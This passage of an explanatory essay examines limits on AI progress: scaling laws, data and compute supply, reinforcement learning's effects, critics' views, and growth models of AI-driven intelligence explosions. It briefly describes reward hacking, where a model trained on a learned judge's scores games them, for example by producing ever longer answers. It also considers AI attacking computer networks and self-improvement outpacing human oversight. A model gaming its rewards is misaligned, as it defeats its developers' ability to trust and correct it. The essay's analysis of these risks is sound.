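| Forecasting the weather on a given day next year | Almost none | Chaos |
| Knowing the result of a long medical trial in advance | Limited | The evidence does not exist yet |
| Draughts | Some, and machines have used it up | A perfect strategy exists |
| Go | Large | Programs have already shown it |
| Proving theorems | Large | Proofs exist that people have missed, and checking them is quick |
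| Finding flaws in software | Large | Flaws survive years of expert review, and tests are quick |
| Doing a known task faster or in more copies | Very large | Physics allows far more than the brain achieves |
| Persuasion and strategy | Unknown | Nobody knows how predictable people are |

Tasks with low headroom tend to be trivial or to depend on information that nobody can get in time. Tasks with high headroom involve searching a huge number of possibilities, with a quick way to check whether a candidate works. Persuasion is hard to classify. Long-range predictions about a particular person may fail for the same reasons as long-range weather forecasts, but a persuader can watch the reaction to each sentence and adjust the next one.

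Premise 1 of the case for concern, that humans are not near the ceiling, is very likely true for at least one task that could do serious harm, namely attacking a computer network. Chaos offers little protection against such an attack, because engineers work hard to make computers predictable. An attacker's experiments take seconds, and the halting problem does not prevent anyone from finding a particular flaw. This does not prove that AI will exceed human ability, since present methods may reach their limits or resources may run out first.

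In computer security, though, people have some control over how much a more capable attacker can achieve. Even the most capable attacker can't find a flaw in a program that has none, and each flaw that developers repair leaves later attackers with one fewer to exploit.

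## Limits of present training methods and resources

The laws of physics allow AI to perform much better than the best humans, but present training methods may not be able to get it there. Language models are trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. Both stages require chips, electricity and money, and the first also requires a great deal of text. Researchers have fitted formulas to performance in both stages, and each formula levels off at some point.

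### Cross-entropy loss

Before each token of its training text, a language model gives every possible token a probability. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next and the logarithm is natural. A probability of 50% costs 0.69, and one of 1% costs 4.6. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

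Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because people's writing is not fully predictable. Suppose half of all writers continue a certain sentence with "tea" and half with "coffee". A model that gives each word a 50% probability has an average loss of 0.69 on that word, the lowest possible. A model that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10% has an average loss of 1.20. Training can remove the extra 0.51 by correcting the second model's probabilities, but it cannot reduce the loss below 0.69 because the writers' choices vary.

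### The scaling law

A scaling law predicts the loss before anyone trains the model. The best-known one comes from a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes and used the results to design a larger one called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters, mainly the network's weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
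- E is the floor, an estimate of the loss that a perfect predictor would have.
- A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the loss that comes from the limited amount of text.

The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results. DeepMind's own fit was faulty, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered when they read the data off a published chart, using the colour of each dot to recover its loss. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. From 240 of the training runs they obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These constants give the following losses:

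| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.817 |

Training requires computing power roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so increasing both tenfold requires about a hundred times as much. The first such increase lowers the total loss by 4.4% and the second by 2.0%. But each removes more than half of the remaining loss above the floor, the level below which adding parameters and data cannot reduce it.

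A small drop in loss per token adds up over a long text. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.088, so over a passage of 1,000 tokens the larger model gives the actual text a probability about e⁸⁸, or 10³⁸, times as high as the smaller model does. That difference may account for much of what separates a coherent argument from one that is plausible but muddled.

The estimate of the floor is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.03, as large as the gap remaining in the table's third row, and DeepMind's original fit gave 1.69. Most of the models used in the fit were far smaller than Chinchilla, so every row of the table is an extrapolation.

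### Why the floor is not a ceiling on capability

A model that reached the floor would be superhuman at many things, because text contains facts about the world as well as people's judgements, and predicting those facts can take more skill than the writer had. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply two primes, but to predict the factors a model has to factor the number, which is far harder. Similarly, someone who writes up an experiment copies the result from an instrument, whereas a model has to understand the experiment to predict the result.

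A model could also come very close to the floor without any of these skills. Lists of prime factors are so rare that mastering them would barely change the average loss. The distance to the floor is therefore weak evidence of which abilities a model still lacks.

The floor on prediction error, E, also depends on the collection of text being predicted. Reinforcement learning does not aim to predict human text, so it can make a model better at proofs without bringing it closer to this floor. Genewein and colleagues think that continued exponential growth in computing power could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability.

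### The supply of human text

A shortage of text would stop progress along the D column of the table long before the loss reached its floor. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the supply of text from the size of Google's index. The index holds about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

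Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the usable stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate adjusts the total stock in two ways. Filtering leaves only 10–40% of the text, because the rest adds little or nothing. Training on the same text several times helps, with diminishing returns, and can be worth up to about five times as much text.

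The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens of text in just under four years, which is why the study's median date for using up the stock is 2028, with a full range of 2026 to 2032. Even a large error in that estimate would not change the date much, since ten times as much text would last only 2.6 years longer.

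Running out of new public text would stop training sets from growing, but it would not make models worse. Developers could still turn to private text, images or video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images could supply about 300 trillion tokens and video about 1,350 trillion. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

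### Synthetic data

Developers can also have models write the training text, but each generation then learns from an imperfect copy of the last. Suppose an unusual fact appears in one of every thousand documents a model writes, and its successor trains on a thousand of them. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, the successor can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained only on the successor's output. The chance is about the same for a one-in-a-trillion fact and a trillion documents. Over successive generations, models keep common material but gradually lose rare material, and they also copy mistakes. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naively repeating this process leads to a plateau and even to decline.

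AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games without declining because search and the rules of Go kept correcting its play. Language models can do something similar by spending extra computing time on answers and training only on those that pass a check. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this method and simulated environments could mean a data shortage slows progress rather than stops it. Their suggestion is most convincing for mathematics and code. When answers can't be checked, a model trains on its confident errors as well as its insights.

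### Chips, electricity and money

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The computing power of the Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

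Demand is growing faster than supply. The computing power used in the largest training runs has risen about fourfold a year over the past decade. If both trends hold, the largest run's share of the world's new chips will grow 1.6-fold a year (4 / 2.5). At that rate, a share of 5% today would reach 100% in a little over six years. Adding chips also yields less than a proportional gain, because much of the time spent running large models goes to moving data between chips and memory.

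Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projected that the largest models of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars, gigawatts of electricity and 1,000 times the computing power of the largest in 2025, equivalent to fourfold growth each year for five years. Google DeepMind commissioned the study, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*. The study concluded that the shortage of data could be overcome, but listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the things that could end the trend.

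Electricity limits how fast developers can build. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, considered plans for single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts and training runs of two to nine months. A nine-month run at one gigawatt would use 6.6 terawatt-hours, about a tenth of what all AI in the United States used in 2024. A country can generate that much for one project, but it is harder to deliver it to a single site on time, and to do so for several competing companies.

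Money may be the first limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, against $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. After three more years at its current rate, Anthropic would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029, roughly the annual output of Italy. The companies' revenue was growing about threefold a year when Epoch AI wrote its 2030 study, so costs that grow fourfold a year would rise faster than revenue. Unless revenue grows faster, spending growth will have to slow before the end of the decade.

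### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Reinforcement learning makes base models, which are language models that have learned only to predict text, much better at mathematics. It does this either by teaching them new ways to reason or by making them more likely to use the ones they already had. If it only does the latter, what a model learned from predicting text limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it.

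Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it has an 80% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, training raises its average score from 5% to 48%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model solves only six.

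*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses did not explain this. The team read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in another test and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add abilities.

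The losses occur on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). Training commits the model to the approaches that succeed most often, so it can lose a rarer approach that some problems require.

But the pattern has exceptions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Training usually raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base models rarely solved, one model's score with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

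Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, since one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

Changing a small share of a model's tokens can produce most of the gain from training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model that training had raised from 10.0% to 19.3% on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They let the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two preferred different tokens. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with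 "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough alone to recover 35%.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities, at least in models this small. But sharpening can make a large difference. Suppose a proof depends on 20 decisions and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If training raises each chance to 80%, the model will succeed about once in 87 attempts, even though it could already take every step before training.

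A model can't learn the decisions a hard proof requires by attempting that proof, since its attempts never earn a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training fails to extend the range of problems a model can solve, and argues that training on a well-chosen sequence of problems can do so. The model could then learn good decisions on easier problems and combine them on harder ones.

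### Where reinforcement learning levels off

More computing power improves reinforcement learning up to a point. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) measuring where that point lies. They fitted this curve to a model's success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training:

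R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half / C)^b)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C is the computing power used, C_half is the amount that gives half of the total gain, and b is the steepness. For example, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with b = 2 and C_half = 5,000 GPU-hours, would reach 40% after 5,000 hours, 52% after 10,000 and 57.6% after 20,000. Another 20,000 hours would add less than two percentage points, bringing it to 59.4%.

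Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling moved when they changed the method or the model. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and a larger model also raised it, and the larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the computing power. The ceiling therefore applies to a particular model and method, and a developer who reaches it can change either.

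*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a similar power law, with a floor on error, to the training of AI agents. Its exponents for three ways of adding data range from about 0.11 to 0.42, so ten times as much data removes between about 22% and 62% of the error above that floor, depending on the kind of data added. Each fit uses only 18 measurements.

Part of the recent growth in reinforcement learning was a one-off, because it started from a small share of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on it for its model R1-Zero, 3.75% of what it had used for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A developer in that position can increase the compute for reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it matches the first stage. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training had started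 to match and overtake the first in compute. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget.

### Tasks that no program can check

Where no program can check the answer, developers can train a second model to imitate human ratings and use its scores as the reward. The first model then learns to produce whatever scores highly, even where the scores are wrong. If the second model slightly overrates long answers, training will produce longer and longer ones. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) states that checks based on fixed rules do not extend to complex tasks and that learned scores are vulnerable to this kind of gaming, called reward hacking.

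Skill learned on checkable tasks might carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that this depends on the model. On many tasks outside mathematics and programming, one of their two models improved while the other got worse after the same training in mathematics. Premise 5 of the case for calm therefore describes present methods fairly well. It would fail if developers found a judge that stays reliable under heavy training. Genewein and colleagues count the lack of such a judge for abilities beyond the human level among the main obstacles to superintelligence.

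### What better algorithms change

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods achieve the same result with less computing power. Estimates of the annual gain range from threefold to sixfold. The lower estimate comes from about a decade of progress in image recognition, with similar results for language. The higher one comes from comparing modern models across many benchmarks. The gap matters because over five years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 243-fold and a sixfold gain to 7,776-fold.

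Multiplying these gains by the growth in hardware gives the growth in effective computing power. The next table shows how many years a thousandfold increase would take.

| Growth in hardware for the largest runs | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year (the past decade) | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 2.5-fold a year (growth in chip sales) | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |
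| None | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Even a complete halt in hardware improvements would delay AI progress by only a few years if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas.

Better algorithms ease the shortages of chips, electricity and money in this way, but not necessarily the shortage of text. A method that halves the number of calculations may still need just as many tokens. The floor E also stays the same, because it is a property of the text. In reinforcement learning, most of the improvements that Khatri and colleagues tested made training reach its ceiling sooner, and only a few raised the ceiling much.

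### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. Even a 0.1% chance per token of a mistake the model can't recover from would ruin nearly every 6,500-token answer.

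The small model that Zhang and colleagues studied wrote answers of that length and got 19% of them right. As with time horizons, the arithmetic leaves out a model's ability to correct itself. The trained model used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the gain.

LeCun also thought that text leaves out too much about the physical world. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

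LeCun's broader claim is harder to dismiss. Genewein and colleagues report fairly wide agreement that the standard recipe of text prediction and fine-tuning is not enough for AGI, and that models still need, among other things, a way to keep learning after training. They also think a model whose training text contained only science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. Today's models may be confined to our concepts in the same way. But developers have already added search, tools and reinforcement learning to text prediction, so the systems built around language models could keep improving even if LeCun is right about language models alone.

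### Marcus on reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. It failed as a forecast that progress would stall, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen more than 40 points above GPT-4's score. In May 2022, Marcus listed things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029, including translating arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's October release included Lean versions of about 42% of its main results, which makes that prediction look doubtful, though translating arbitrary proofs is a demanding standard.

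Another was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary words. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted translation of 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is impressive, but a translation is easier to specify because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do.

Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Marcus has also long argued for combining neural networks with systems that follow exact rules. A language model that submits its proofs to Lean is one such combination. Unreliability is less reassuring where failure has few consequences. An attacker whose method works one time in ten, and who can try it 50 times unnoticed, has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

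### Ord on cost and a slowdown

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power. One of his reasons is that reinforcement learning extracts little information from each attempt. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit, even if the attempt ran to 16,000 tokens, whereas in text prediction the model can learn from every token.

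His other concern is inference, the computing that a model does each time someone uses it. A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer thinking with every answer. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. The cost per token can also rise with length. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6's response time grows with the square of the length of the text it processes, so ten times the text takes about a hundred times as long. For Claude 5 the growth was nearly linear, which suggests that better design can avoid much of this extra cost.

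The price of using AI models has fallen fast enough to offset a large increase in the amount of reasoning they do per task. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. If prices keep falling 5-fold a year, a task that costs 100 times too much today will become affordable in just under three years. But part of the fall comes from competition between sellers, which can't keep lowering prices indefinitely, and the newest models may need more computing per answer.

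Epoch's index showed no slowdown up to September 2026, but that cannot refute a forecast about 2027, and the supply figures support Ord. Spending on computing is growing faster than chip output, and the one-off gain from reinforcement learning catching up with the first stage of training is used up. If the largest runs slowed to the growth rate of chip sales, a thousandfold increase in effective computing power would take 3.4 years instead of 2.8, assuming the lower estimate for algorithmic progress. Progress would slow noticeably but would not stop this decade.

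## What happens when AI does AI research

The forecast of a slowdown assumes that algorithms will keep improving at about their past rate. Until recently, people made nearly all of those improvements. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, algorithms may improve faster and partly make up for the shortages of chips, text and money.

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about what the term covers. METR (2026) notes that some apply it to any feedback from AI's capabilities to its own improvement, others only to growth faster than exponential, and others only to AI that improves itself without people. Feedback of the first kind already exists. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI able to design its own successor unaided did not exist yet and was not inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready for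 it.

An intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI improves AI and the pace of improvement itself rises. Feedback alone does not guarantee one.

### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The British mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea in 1965. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes his argument, which runs as follows:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
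2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and so on.

Even if every machine designs a better one, the total improvement can be small, so the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow is not guaranteed. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and each later percentage improvement is half the previous one. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If every improvement were 10% instead, fifty steps would multiply capability by 117.

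The argument therefore needs another premise, that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give two ways this premise could fail. Good ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or the loop may have to wait for something AI cannot supply. Even if every step is a 10% improvement and takes the same time, growth is only exponential, and the growth rate rises only if the steps get bigger or quicker.

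### Chollet's objection

François Chollet disputed the argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. His first point was that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A person who grew up outside human society would not invent calculus, because most of what people can do rests on language, books, tools and institutions that others built. On this view, a machine with a better brain would gain less than Good supposed, because its surroundings would still limit what it could do.

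Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied that brains matter too. A chimpanzee that grows up among people and books does not become an engineer. A language model also starts with much of what civilisation has written down. But Chollet's point about surroundings still partly applies to AI research, because even a brilliant researcher would make slow progress without chips to run experiments on.

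He also argued that science is already a self-improving system. Each discovery gives scientists better tools for making the next, and their numbers and budgets have grown exponentially, yet he judged that progress has been roughly steady. In the Interconnects blog post *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar case about AI. He cites the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. Lambert also expects friction within the self-improvement loop, because agents lose and repeat more work as a company puts more of them on a problem.

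The history of science shows what happens when research gets harder and population and budgets mostly determine how fast the number of researchers grows. When AI does the research, its discoveries can also enlarge the workforce, since an algorithm that halves the compute needed to run a model allows twice as many copies to run on the same chips. Whether this outweighs the growing difficulty is a quantitative question, so both sides of the debate need a model of growth to answer it.

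### The growth equation

The standard model describes how fast capability, A, rises at each level it reaches:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

The constant k sets the overall speed, and r measures the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and the formula gives an infinite value for A at a finite date.

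The case r = 2 is easy to solve, because 1/A then falls by k every year. Starting from A = 1,

A(t) = 1 / (1 − kt)

With k = 0.25 a year, A becomes infinite after four years. The next table compares this curve with those of two weaker loops that start at the same level and speed.

| Years | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
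| 3 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.07 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.16 | 2.55 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With r = 2, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. But after the first year, the three curves are only 5% apart, which is far too close to tell them apart with today's measures of capability.

Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something will stop the growth first. The models may still be useful if capability follows the curve for much of its rise, just as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that will later run out of food.

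### Duplicated effort and ideas that get harder to find

Economists who study research split r into parts that they can try to measure. The usual starting point is an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, δ is their basic productivity, and A is now the efficiency of AI algorithms. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 2^0.7, or about 1.62, times as much. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find because the easiest improvements are made first, which is called fishing out.

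With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. Now let AI do all the research. The AI workforce equals the available computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A, so L = C × A. Putting that into the equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the standard model with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that a bigger workforce speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

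If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, a doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which then produces 1.62 times as much, while the difficulty rises by a factor of 1.41. Efficiency therefore grows 15% faster, and the next doubling comes sooner. If β were 0.9 instead, difficulty would rise by a factor of 1.87 and the growth rate would fall by 13%.

A 2025 Forethought study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examines whether software improvements alone could sustain such a loop. Better algorithms can run on existing chips, while new chips, as sceptics often point out, take years to design and make.

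Researchers compare λ and β by estimating how many times efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. A ratio above 1 means that λ exceeds β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates: 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. The ranges around the chess and image recognition estimates include 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, judge the data too weak to settle whether λ exceeds β and call for experiments to measure the returns directly.

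### Why the length of each round matters

The standard model leaves out the time it takes to build a successor, treating improvement as continuous, as if every gain in capability immediately sped up research. In practice, a company designs an AI system, trains it for months, tests it and only then uses it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

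He first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching an asymptote. If capability, A, improves at a rate of A × log A, which rises slightly faster than A, it grows as a double exponential. Starting from 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four, but it is finite on every date. The equation could apply if the research done by each AI worker rose with the logarithm of the number of workers, perhaps because they learned a little from one another.

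In the continuous model, growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote occurs only in a narrow range of cases. It is the normal case when the loop runs in separate rounds. Suppose each round adds the square of the current level, which is the discrete version of the r = 2 case. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If every round takes a year, there is still no asymptote, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

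An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year do not add up to any finite total.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount. They need not grow from round to round, and can even shrink a little.

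Both conditions must hold. An AI that improved itself a millionfold in each round would still not reach an asymptote if every round took at least a week.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example that meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

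Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories and tests need that long. The first four doublings happen as before, but after that speed doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, though much faster than the original 41% a year.

Ord thinks such a floor is likely. Some loops are very short, as when an agent rewrites the software that connects it to its tools, but they change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Better initial training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks it plausible that growth would go through four phases: exponential growth from human research, acceleration while AI shortens the rounds, faster exponential growth once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally a levelling-off.

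An observer in the middle of the acceleration could not tell how it would end. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but if that pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every future date. The outcome depends on how the rate of improvement changes with capability from then on, and near the borderline between two kinds of growth, small errors in estimating that relationship change the answer.

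AI-driven research could be dangerous even if the curve of progress had no asymptote. If AI sped up research tenfold and left the curve otherwise unchanged, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond.

### When people do the remaining work

All of these equations assume that AI does the whole job. While it does only part, the rest sets the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as Anthropic's model produced more code, human review of that code became the constraint. The company recognised this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

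overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this formula, p is the share of total time the step took before it got faster, and s is how many times faster it became. If engineers spend 60% of their time writing code and AI makes that ten times as fast, they finish 2.2 times as much work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they would finish only 2.5 times as much, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

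Amdahl's law assumes a fixed recipe, in which every project needs the same mix of tasks. Researchers may be able to change the mix and do more of whatever has become cheap, for instance by running many simple experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Tadepalli's model includes this with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0 the recipe is fixed, and higher values make it more flexible. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour the same staff can produce at most

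(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

times as much research as they could on their own.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Fixed recipe (σ = 0) | Flexible recipe (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

So two people who agree that AI can do 90% of AI research may disagree by a factor of 37 about how much it could help, and nobody has measured σ well. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. At σ = 1, there would be no limit to how much AI could help. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* assumes σ = 1 when it calculates that automating only 13% of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. The article acknowledges that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, and that in an economy with bottlenecks growth would trail off unless AI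 took over new tasks fast enough to offset them.

Chips for experiments could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments and other preparatory work. A million AI researchers who had to share the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. But they might also design experiments that need less computing, or learn more from each one.

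Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace chips. Their answers ranged from hardly at all to easily, depending on how they set up the model. Data on four companies over ten years may be too limited to settle the question.

Bottlenecks can also turn an explosion into a spurt, though from outside the two would look the same at the start. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that cost the same, and AI finds ways to improve only one of them. Those improvements can at most halve the total cost. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues note that if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improving the program can at most double its speed.

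### Efficiency and capability

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, because only the total amount of research labour matters. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability, in his narrower use of the word, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly:

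- If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but people still have to do the rest, and their work comes to set the pace.
- If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same computing power has to cover all of them. No additional researchers arrive to do the work.

For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates whether doubling research effort yields more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going, which a result above 1 would mean. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency, just above 1, and 3.45 for capability. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in its tests, from which he infers that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people. If horizons grow more slowly on real research than on METR's tasks, as Naam believes,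 the estimate is too high, but it would have to be more than three times too high for the true value to fall below 1.

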